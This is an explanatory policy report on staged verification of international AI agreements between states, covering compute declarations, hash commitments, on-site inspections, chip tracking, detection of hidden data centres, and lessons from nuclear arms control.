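# Staged verification of AI agreements, from declarations to hardware-backed guarantees

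## What an AI agreement must verify, and four ways to cheat on it

Verification of an AI agreement is how states that have promised to limit or disclose their AI development check whether the others are keeping that promise. Staged verification introduces these checks over time. The parties begin with what they can do immediately, such as exchanging lists of their chips and letting inspectors in, and add stronger technical checks as engineers finish them. A stage is a period in which one set of checks is in force.

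Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two role names from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Prover is the state showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the state or international body checking it. In some agreements, each state plays both roles, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. In such an agreement, a government that demands an intrusive inspection of its rival will have to host the same kind of inspection itself.

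Diplomacy has not yet produced limits on AI, which would need verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI, which needs no verification, and a channel for incidents, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

### Why proposals count computation

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive and carry them off, but compute requires physical chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to build verification on compute: the most advanced models need it, large amounts of it are visible because they fill data centres, owners can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies have much of it. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced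 AI chips. Baker and colleagues decided against counting electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored algorithms, which take up too little space.

Most proposals are designed to detect large training runs. Training creates a model. Thousands of chips process a vast amount of text or other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. (Using the finished model, for instance to answer customers, is called "inference".) Training is arithmetic, so the size of a run is the number of additions and multiplications in it, abbreviated as FLOP. An outsider can estimate that number by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

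The operation count is a stand-in for the dangers people worry about. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the rules would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule, so they check for large training runs instead. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as turning governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A limit on the size of training runs turns the goal of preventing dangerous AI into such a claim.

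The number of operations is an imperfect stand-in for a model's capability, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations each year. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. A fixed limit on operations therefore becomes looser over time, even if everyone obeys it.

### Correct and complete

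Verification starts with the declaration, a state's formal statement of its chips, sites and large training runs. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on the list. Baker and colleagues count two kinds of omission, in which the Prover leaves out either a large cluster of chips or a large use of a known cluster.

Completeness is much harder to check. If a state declares a data centre with 50,000 chips, inspectors can go there and count them. But if it declares twenty data centres, counting chips at those twenty won't show whether there is a twenty-first. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, and they offer a partial way around it. Because the supply of chips is finite, the more of them the Verifier can account for in permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. This only works if the Verifier knows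 the total, though, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would undermine it.

### What access gives away

States have a good reason to resist giving inspectors more access, even when it would help resolve doubts about a declaration. An inspector who comes to confirm compliance sees other things too. Researchers call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it long predates AI. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an earlier case, the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about other things as well, but the treaty they signed that year left out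 underground tests, which alone needed intrusive checks.

In an AI agreement, the risk of disclosure depends on which secret is revealed. An enemy could use a list of data centres as a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Records of what the chips are doing are more sensitive because they contain the models and algorithms themselves, and a Verifier that stole those would have what it was competing for. According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff also depends on how much a check reveals beyond compliance and how much the Verifier's spies already know. A check that revealed only "compliant" or "not compliant" might avoid the tradeoff altogether, and much of the hardware in the later stages is an attempt to build one.

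A state can cheaply commit to a declaration now and reveal it later, without new hardware. Suppose it has a data centre whose location it is not ready to reveal. Its officials write down the coordinates and "50,000 chips", add a long random number, and put the text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. They give the Verifier only the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, and the random number prevents the Verifier from hashing every plausible location until one matches. A year later, just before an inspection, the officials hand over the text and the random number, and the Verifier applies the same formula. If the strings match, this is the text the officials wrote a year ago, because finding a second text with the same hash is also infeasible.

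This is a hash commitment. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten used one to design a treaty declaration, with North Korea's nuclear programme as their case. The state commits to its entire list of sites at the outset. The hashes form a tree, so one string at the top stands for the whole list, and officials can reveal any single site on it without exposing the rest. The same method works for computation. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the Verifier receives only signed hashes of what the chips did, and later picks random samples for examination in a secure environment.

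A state can commit to a false list as easily as to an honest one, but committing prevents it from changing the list after it learns what the Verifier knows. If the Verifier names a suspicious location, the Prover has to show whether that location was on the list from the start.

### A reference agreement

The following agreement is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has proposed it. Its outline resembles Daley's example, a US-China deal to declare large training runs in advance.

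Two states take part in the agreement. Each declares 1,000,000 covered chips, meaning AI accelerators of a type that the agreement requires it to declare, all in the class of Nvidia's H100. Each state's chips are in 20 data centres, with an average of 50,000 per site. Each state may carry out training runs above 10²⁶ operations but must declare every one.

This is lenient by the standards of the literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in existing proposals. The three that set a threshold for licensing or monitoring runs place it between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations, and proposed outright bans start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷.

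A cheater would need about 2.9 million chip-days on H100-class chips to do 10²⁶ operations. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day.

| Chips used | Share of one side's fleet | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 50,000 (one average site) | 5% | 58 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 290 |

A Prover could therefore account honestly for 99% of a fleet this size and still break the central rule within a year, using another 10,000 chips that it did not declare. Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop being worthwhile at about nine months (central estimate 8.6, interval 6.1 to 14.2), because a developer who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, overtakes one who started earlier. A run of 290 days is slightly past that point. However, the estimate is for ordinary developers watching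 their costs, and a state that could not hide more chips might accept the delay.

The result depends on the threshold. If the two states had chosen 10²⁵ operations, the same 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days, and 1,000 chips could reach it in 290 days. A stricter limit therefore requires checks that can detect fewer chips or shorter runs.

### The four cheats

The crudest way to break the agreement is to use a hidden site. The Prover holds back some chips it already owned when the agreement began and runs them in a data centre outside the declared 20. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites may miss anything smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if the owner is actively hiding them, though they think a site of the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Both rows of the table are therefore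 possible.

The Prover can also be honest at first and later divert new chips between the factory and the declared data centre. This too creates a cluster that the Verifier does not know about, but because very few companies make these chips and their key components, the Verifier can start counting new chips at the factory. It cannot do this for chips that left the factory years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that further work would trace much of the remainder but still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

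An undeclared training run at a declared site doesn't require hiding any chips, so inspectors who count the accelerators will find every one in its rack. In this scenario, one average site trains an undeclared model for 58 days while its operators log the hours as inference for customers.

In the last cheat, the Prover declares the run but lies about it. It might report 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations when the true figure is four times that, or submit a different model for safety testing than the one the run produced. The reference agreement is meant to warn each side about what the other is building, so a false description defeats it about as thoroughly as not declaring the run at all.

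Only the false description makes the information listed about training runs incorrect. The other three are omissions, which are hard to disprove.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three sub-problems. Detecting hidden capacity succeeds if all existing chips above the threshold are found and brought under monitoring. Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition succeeds if all new chips above the threshold also come under monitoring. Preventing escape from the control regime succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement. Two of the four ways to cheat count as escape, and the other two each correspond closely to one of the remaining sub-problems. Baker and colleagues divide the problem differently, grouping all undeclared clusters together and separating the two kinds of cheating that happen at known sites.

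| Cheat | Sub-problem in Koopmanschap and Barten | What the Verifier must establish, in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Detect hidden capacity | There are no undeclared clusters |
| Diverted new chips | Prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition | There are no undeclared clusters |
| Undeclared run at a declared site | Prevent escape | All use of declared clusters is accounted for |
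| Falsely described run | Prevent escape | Declared work happened as described |

The four ways to cheat are worth distinguishing because a check that works on one can be useless against another. For example, counting the chips in a data hall does not reveal a false description, and re-running a sample of declared work does not reveal a hidden site.

The three sub-problems also differ in how they change over time. If the parties solve acquisition, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection is the first to become unworkable as the threshold falls. The eight proposals they compare give detection less attention than they give escape. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and does not model two rivals checking each other.

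A Prover that means to cheat will pick the method least likely to get it caught. If a set of checks would expose three of the cheats 90% of the time but the fourth only 20% of the time, a cheating Prover has about a 20% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues state this rule but add that a Prover might instead combine small violations, such as 5,000 hidden chips and 5,000 diverted ones, each too few to stand out. They suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the one in the agreement, perhaps at half. Checks can still deter cheating without being certain to detect it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a cheater wants to stay secret and that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure times the harm from exposure exceeds the gain.

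### The stages

The stages run roughly from what states could do now to what engineers have yet to finish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years. In the first stage, the parties exchange declarations and compare them with what they can learn from outside. In the second, inspectors visit the declared sites, and in stronger versions some of them stay. The third adds off-chip devices, such as network taps and power sensors, which technicians install beside chips already in use. In the fourth, the chips provide attestation, a signed statement of their identity and the software they are running. In the last stage, the Prover supplies cryptographic proofs that a model came from the declared training run, or that an output came from the declared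 model, without handing over the model or its data.

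## Why proposals put the weakest checks first

The first of these stages is the easiest to cheat. A Verifier with only a declaration and outside observation would probably miss an undeclared 58-day training run at one of the 20 declared sites. Inspectors or instruments inside the building would have a better chance of catching it, yet most proposals leave them until later. The parties could instead admit intrusive inspectors at the start and replace them with less revealing technology as it matures, or they could sign nothing until the technology is ready.

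### Declarations need no invention

Governments already collect a form of declaration from their own companies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a US executive order required reports on large training runs from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. These rules rely on the companies' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical way to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

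The stronger checks differ widely in how close they are to use. Samar Ansari, who wrote *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if production systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if it is only a concept. Ansari also judges how well each mechanism suits different settings, from domestic regulation to a treaty among many states, and concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. These are seven that Ansari considers well suited to such a treaty:

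| Mechanism | How it works | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for recognising AI work |
| Chip registry | A register follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
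| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Records kept during training let a Verifier check how a model came about | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops working unless it receives regular authorisation | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | A large run can start only after several governments sign for it | Speculative |

Physical inspection and power monitoring are exceptions to Ansari's conclusion because they suit a treaty and already exist. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, using published work and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so secret or commercial projects may be further along.

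Technical readiness explains why proofs of training come late, but not why inspections should come after declarations, because inspections could begin as soon as the states agreed to them. Ansari, for example, proposes building governance in layers, with domestic regulation first, then bilateral enforcement, then a multilateral treaty. Inspections are in the last layer even though they are deployable today.

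*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) offers a better explanation, because it sorts its ten methods by whose consent each one needs. A state can study satellite images, customs records, bank transfers and electricity use, and listen to whistleblowers, without its rival's permission, but it needs that permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Tracking chips' locations, or having chips report forbidden uses automatically, requires an agreement on how manufacturers build them. The methods also need more research in roughly that order. Wasil and colleagues call the first group a valuable starting point and the last a long-term goal. None of the ten is a declaration, because they were looking for ways to catch a state that is trying to hide something.

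### A count before an attestation

A second reason for the usual order is that the stronger checks depend on the weaker ones, which would be true even if every tool were ready now. Suppose that 990,000 of a state's chips attest to running approved software. The Verifier can tell that 10,000 are missing only if it already knows from a count that there should be 1,000,000. The inspectors doing that count need a declaration to check, because otherwise they don't know which buildings to visit.

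This seems to me the strongest of the arguments, although it supports only the order of the tasks, not how far apart they should be. A treaty could follow that order and still require the declaration in January, the count in February and attestation in March. Some earlier checks also catch less without later technology. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors will probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run inside a known data centre.

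Another reason to count chips early is that they are hardest to count once they have left the factory, so each year without declarations adds to the stock that someone must trace later. The delay also makes the later stages harder. Wasil and colleagues point out that advanced chips without built-in verification features are already in circulation, and a system that relied on such features would have to retrofit those chips or phase them out.

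In a paper the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary and do not arrange them in a strict sequence. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

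In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes stages based on the quality of the verification tools, which engineers gradually make more precise and harder to fool. An early tool might support a broad claim, such as that a group of chips is only running finished models. A more precise one might show that a particular training run used the agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies develop this equipment and stand to benefit if governments want it, but publishing failures is a good sign.

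If the tools improve in this way, a stage could include a crude version of a check planned for a later stage. The parties to an agreement might install simple power sensors when inspections begin, use them only to flag large discrepancies, and rely on them more once the red team has stopped defeating them.

### What states are willing to show

Governments also start with weak checks because weak checks reveal less. For example, Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the incident channel between the United States and China would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. A state can report such incidents without saying how many chips it has or where they are.

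Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published two months earlier, predicted this kind of start. It forecast a process of at least one to two years, leading to a layered arrangement with narrow confidence-building measures on risks both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

Revealing some technical information may also carry little risk. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two. If that is right, states could safely declare more than a list of buildings in the first stage, though it would not follow that they could safely open their training logs.

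How much secret information a check exposes also depends on how inspectors carry it out. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the shapes underneath. A similar method for data centres might allow inspectors in much earlier than the usual order suggests.

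### The nuclear precedent

The New START example comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which also makes the main historical argument for starting with an incomplete system. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest verification system in each grew out of a weaker one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, first applied its safeguards only to research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s it extended them to all nuclear facilities that states declared, and in the 1990s it began looking for undeclared ones in many countries. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other intelligence to verify their first arms treaties. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range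 missiles, where the stakes were higher, in 1991. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

Baker therefore advises building a limited system for AI first and giving it flexible authorities, meaning legal powers broad enough that inspectors can do more later without a new treaty. States would learn in a low-stakes setting that they can tolerate inspections. When political will appeared, perhaps suddenly, they could quickly close the gaps in the system.

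The record supports this advice less firmly than it first appears to. In Baker's cases, strong systems followed weak ones, but there is no comparison case in which states tried to start with a strong system, so we can't tell whether the weak phase was necessary. It was certainly harmful. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under IAEA agreements that negotiators had designed around declared sites. Iraq's secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

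This failure was the main reason governments agreed to strengthen the system, which years of routine inspections had not persuaded them to do. Experience helped in a different way. When the IAEA looked at its existing agreements, it found powers it had never used, including the right to take environmental samples, and it could start using them immediately.

The IAEA missed some secret programmes under those agreements, but each was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The weak stage was survivable partly because building a bomb takes years. In the reference agreement, 50,000 chips at one site finish a run in 58 days, so a Verifier that learned from its mistakes as slowly as the IAEA did would learn far too late.

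It is also unclear who would learn from the early stages. Asia Society finds that in both countries the officials who know how to test AI models mostly lack authority, while those with authority lack the specialised knowledge. Experience from one stage also helps in the next only if the people who gained it are still in their posts. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

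### Small promises for weak checks

The last reason for going slowly is fear of a sudden shift in power. A state that stops a major AI project and then learns that its rival carried on may never catch up. If the parties take small steps, neither can lose much on any one of them.

This is a good argument for small promises, but it counts against using weak checks on large ones. Baker observes that where verification is weak and both sides know it, each has more reason to break the agreement before the other does. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

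A small model with invented numbers shows how checks and promises trade off. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, and values racing ahead at 2 whatever its rival does. If it holds back and the rival cheats, it gets 0. If the rival complies with probability p, holding back without verification has an expected value of 3p, so the state should hold back only if p is above two-thirds.

If a check exposes a cheat with probability d, early enough for the honest state to rejoin the race and still get 2, holding back is worth 3p + 2d(1 − p). The state should then hold back if p is above (2 − 2d)/(3 − 2d).

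| Chance of exposing a cheat in time (d) | Confidence in the rival needed before holding back (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 17% |

A weak check barely changes the decision, but the parties can also reduce the confidence needed by promising less. If being cheated leaves the honest state with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needs falls to 50% without any verification, the same as with a check that works half the time. The reference agreement is a small promise in this sense, because a state that declares its training runs can keep training. If its rival cheats, the state loses some warning but doesn't fall behind because it stopped training.

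The model does not cover the harder case, in which a state gains more from being the only one to cheat than from mutual restraint. Such a state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was honest. Only the prospect of being caught and punished could stop it, so weak checks would help even less than they do in the model.

### Starting with inspectors

Small commitments may not be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI by restricting both the scale of training and some kinds of research. Such an agreement would require each side to give up a great deal immediately, so it would need strong checks from the first day, and the strongest check now available is on-site inspection.

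An inspector can also do more than any single instrument, such as counting chips, comparing records, asking engineers difficult questions and noticing a locked door. Wasil and colleagues think that enough access for inspectors would make a verification system much more robust, and they note that states can adjust that access to whatever level they will tolerate. At the most demanding level, inspectors could examine a whole AI laboratory.

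This order also gives governments a reason to help develop less intrusive checks. A government that has foreign inspectors in its data centres will want to get rid of them, and it can do so by helping to finish a sensor or a cryptographic proof that does the same job while revealing less. In the usual order, each new stage brings more intrusion, so a government that is comfortable with declarations may be content to stop there.

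A state can send inspectors home but cannot undo what they have learned about its algorithms. If inspections come first, it therefore reveals the most when it trusts its rival least, and better technology later does not recover those secrets. Starting with inspectors makes sense if leaders on both sides are already frightened enough to accept this loss of secrecy and believe the danger will arrive before better tools do. It also requires trained inspectors, and the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes suggests that neither government could send many soon.

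Ansari writes that ordinary visits can be used now, but the highest level of audit in the literature is not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring. A state that admits inspectors might therefore receive only moderate assurance in return.

### Waiting for the technology

The opposite approach is to build the tools first and sign afterwards. Its attraction, as Harack (2026) describes it in *AI Verification*, is that new tools could make rules on AI credible without states or companies having to expose their secrets. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues similarly in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or its data. If both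 governments prefer this kind of check, it may be easier to agree on than inspections, even if it takes longer.

Waiting also avoids the danger of a false sense of security. If states sign an agreement with weak checks, officials may treat the problem as solved and cut funding for better ones. Ansari advises governments to pay for research on unfinished mechanisms instead of writing rules that depend on them as though they already existed.

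Many people inside the AI companies want tools built to control the pace of automated AI development. On 28 July 2026, staff of leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed. They wrote that companies and countries may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,171 signatories soon after publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later put the number above 1,300.

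The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but do not ask governments to use it yet. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarises the request as "Build the brake" and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about developing the tools for the government to use later if necessary. The statement does not say that other steps should wait. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

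A strict technology-first order works only if the danger doesn't arrive before the technology does. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but the on-chip tools would take years to develop and more years to spread. Ansari warns that governments may lose their chance in the meantime. They can require new features in AI chips because so few companies make the chips, but that leverage will shrink as more countries learn to manufacture advanced chips and developers become able to spread training across many smaller sites.

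Waiting for stronger verification tools before signing an agreement also assumes that governments will sign once the tools work. The nuclear test ban gives reason for doubt. Baker describes a network of 300 sensor stations intended to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, which has picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty it was built for has still not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the lack of robust verification as a large part of why an AI arms race seems inevitable, but reports no clear consensus on how much finished tools would change political decisions.

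| Order | What it assumes about political will | What it assumes about time |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest checks first | States will exchange lists now and accept stronger checks later | Cheating in the early stages will not do decisive harm |
| Inspectors first | States will show sensitive sites to a rival at the outset | The danger is too close to wait for better tools |
| Technology first | States will sign once the tools work | The danger will hold off until the tools are finished and installed |

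Most proposals put the weakest checks first, probably because governments then have to accept the least at the beginning. The weakness of this order is that governments may not agree to more later, so an early stage can become permanent. The best arguments for the technology-first order are about what to fund. They are not reasons to delay declarations, which become harder to check with every year that chips go uncounted. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Engineers could then develop the later stages while the two governments negotiate the first.

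## Declarations and data exchange

Before anything else, the two governments would have to settle what goes into a declaration. A single figure of "1,000,000 covered chips" would be nearly useless, because the Verifier has nothing to compare a national total with. A useful declaration breaks the total into entries that someone outside the Prover's government has some chance of checking. For one site in the reference agreement, the entries might look like this:

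| Entry | Example | What the Verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and count | 50,000 chips, H100 class | Sales records, and later an inspector's count |
| Serial numbers | One for each chip | The manufacturer's records and the lists for other sites |
| Location | Coordinates of the building | Satellite images |
| Power capacity | 60 megawatts | The grid connection and cooling equipment |
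| Planned training runs | Start date and 2 × 10²⁶ operations | What 50,000 chips can do in the time |
| Model identifier | A hash of the finished model | The model that the Prover later submits for testing |

The Verifier can also compare the entries with one another. Fifty thousand H100s should draw about 50 megawatts. If the Prover declares 50,000 chips at a site with an 80-megawatt grid connection, the site could power another 30,000. The owner may have planned for growth, but the Verifier can ask what the spare power is for. Fifty thousand chips also need about 116 days for 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the Prover reports that such a run took 60 days, it either used more chips than it declared or did fewer operations.

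Baker and colleagues think that declaring individual chips is not strictly necessary but makes verification easier. Without serial numbers, a Prover could show the same chips at two sites on different dates. Serial numbers also give each chip a history that begins at the factory.

The most sensitive entry covers planned runs. Harack and colleagues describe a full training plan as the data, the algorithms, the settings, and either the model's initial weights or a verifiable source of randomness for generating them. Anyone who had all of this could reproduce the model, so a state is unlikely to hand it over. The state could instead declare only the size, place and dates of the run and give the Verifier a hash commitment to the rest. Harack and colleagues think incomplete plans might still be useful and that states might accept them more readily.

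A model identifier is a hash of the model. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash, so the Prover can't declare one model and later submit another for testing. But the hash doesn't show which training run produced the model, so a Prover could declare a weak model's hash from the start and claim the model came from a large run.

The parties also have to decide which state declares which chips. A developer can rent computing power in a third country, and each state could then leave those chips off its list with a plausible excuse. Access to chips abroad is already an issue between the United States and China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. A declaration should therefore cover the chips that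 a state's developers use abroad as well as those on its own territory.

### Keeping the list current

A list of chips goes out of date as chips arrive and leave. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full data every six months and notified each other of individual changes in between. An AI agreement could do the same. The number of chips at the start of a period, plus arrivals and minus departures, must equal the number at the end. If a Prover declares 1,000,000 chips in January, followed by 60,000 arrivals and 20,000 departures, it should declare 1,040,000 in July.

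The parties need to track chips leaving the declared stock as carefully as those entering it. Chips break and owners replace them, so a Prover could report 20,000 working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site, which would then have twice the number it needs. The agreement could require the owner to keep retired chips until someone from the other side has watched them being destroyed.

An exchange every six months is too slow for training runs, because one average site can finish a run at the threshold in 58 days. For the warning to be useful, the Prover has to declare a run before it begins.

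### Searching for a discrepancy

A declaration by itself establishes only what the Prover's officials asserted and when. Baker and colleagues point out that an honest declaration can reveal a violation of the agreement, in which case the Verifier needs no further evidence. But a state that has decided to cheat is unlikely to report it.

A declaration still lets the Verifier look for discrepancies instead of violations, and discrepancies are easier to find and much easier to prove to others. Suppose its analysts notice a windowless building with enough cooling equipment for 12 megawatts of computers. Without a declaration, they would have to find out what the computers are doing, which they can't learn from photographs of the roof. If the Prover has submitted what it says is a complete list of its sites and this building is not on it, they only have to show that the building contains covered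 chips.

Lying also becomes more work, because a false entry has to agree with the chip maker's sales figures, the power company's bills and the Prover's next declaration, and the Prover may not control all of these.

Discrepancies of this kind mostly concern buildings and chips. Harack and colleagues say that outside observation can help states understand a rival's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but that states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of what the chips are computing. At this stage, a Verifier is therefore much more likely to find an undeclared data centre than an undeclared use of a declared one.

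### Looking for 10,000 chips

Suppose the Prover truthfully declares 1,000,000 chips but keeps another 10,000 in an undeclared building. The Verifier can look for those 10,000 chips in several ways without entering the country's data centres.

To estimate a rival's total number of chips, a Verifier can start with the chip makers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory inside AI accelerators. Each type of accelerator contains a fixed number of memory stacks, so memory shipments provide a second estimate of how many chips exist. The estimate has to be very accurate, because a 1% error in the rival's total is 10,000 chips, as many as the entire hidden site holds.

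Factory records are also less useful when the Prover controls the factory. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own, although he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, its officials would supply both the declaration and the production records the United States would use to check it.

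According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's researchers have used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips (78%) to an owner, but have located only 15% at identified facilities. Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A broader search could locate more chips, since Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It started with public documents and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images.

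If analysts did equally well with the Prover's fleet, they would know where about 150,000 chips (15%) were and who owned about 780,000 (78%). But knowing the owner does not help much if the owner is cooperating with its government. A company that openly bought 300,000 chips could keep 10,000 of them anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might remain untraced as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster, but this limit holds only if the known owners are honest.

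Analysts can look for data centres in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

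The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The hidden site in the example would be right at the limit, so a careful Prover would split it in two. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, the Prover could put 1,000 chips in each of ten buildings that look like hotels from above.

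Electricity records are another way to find data centres, which draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to examine one at a time, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues counted electricity monitoring among the methods that need no permission from the rival. Koopmanschap and Barten say it requires the utility's cooperation, which seems right for records of individual customers. A utility in the Prover's country is unlikely to give those records to a foreign government, and they won't include a site that generates its own power.

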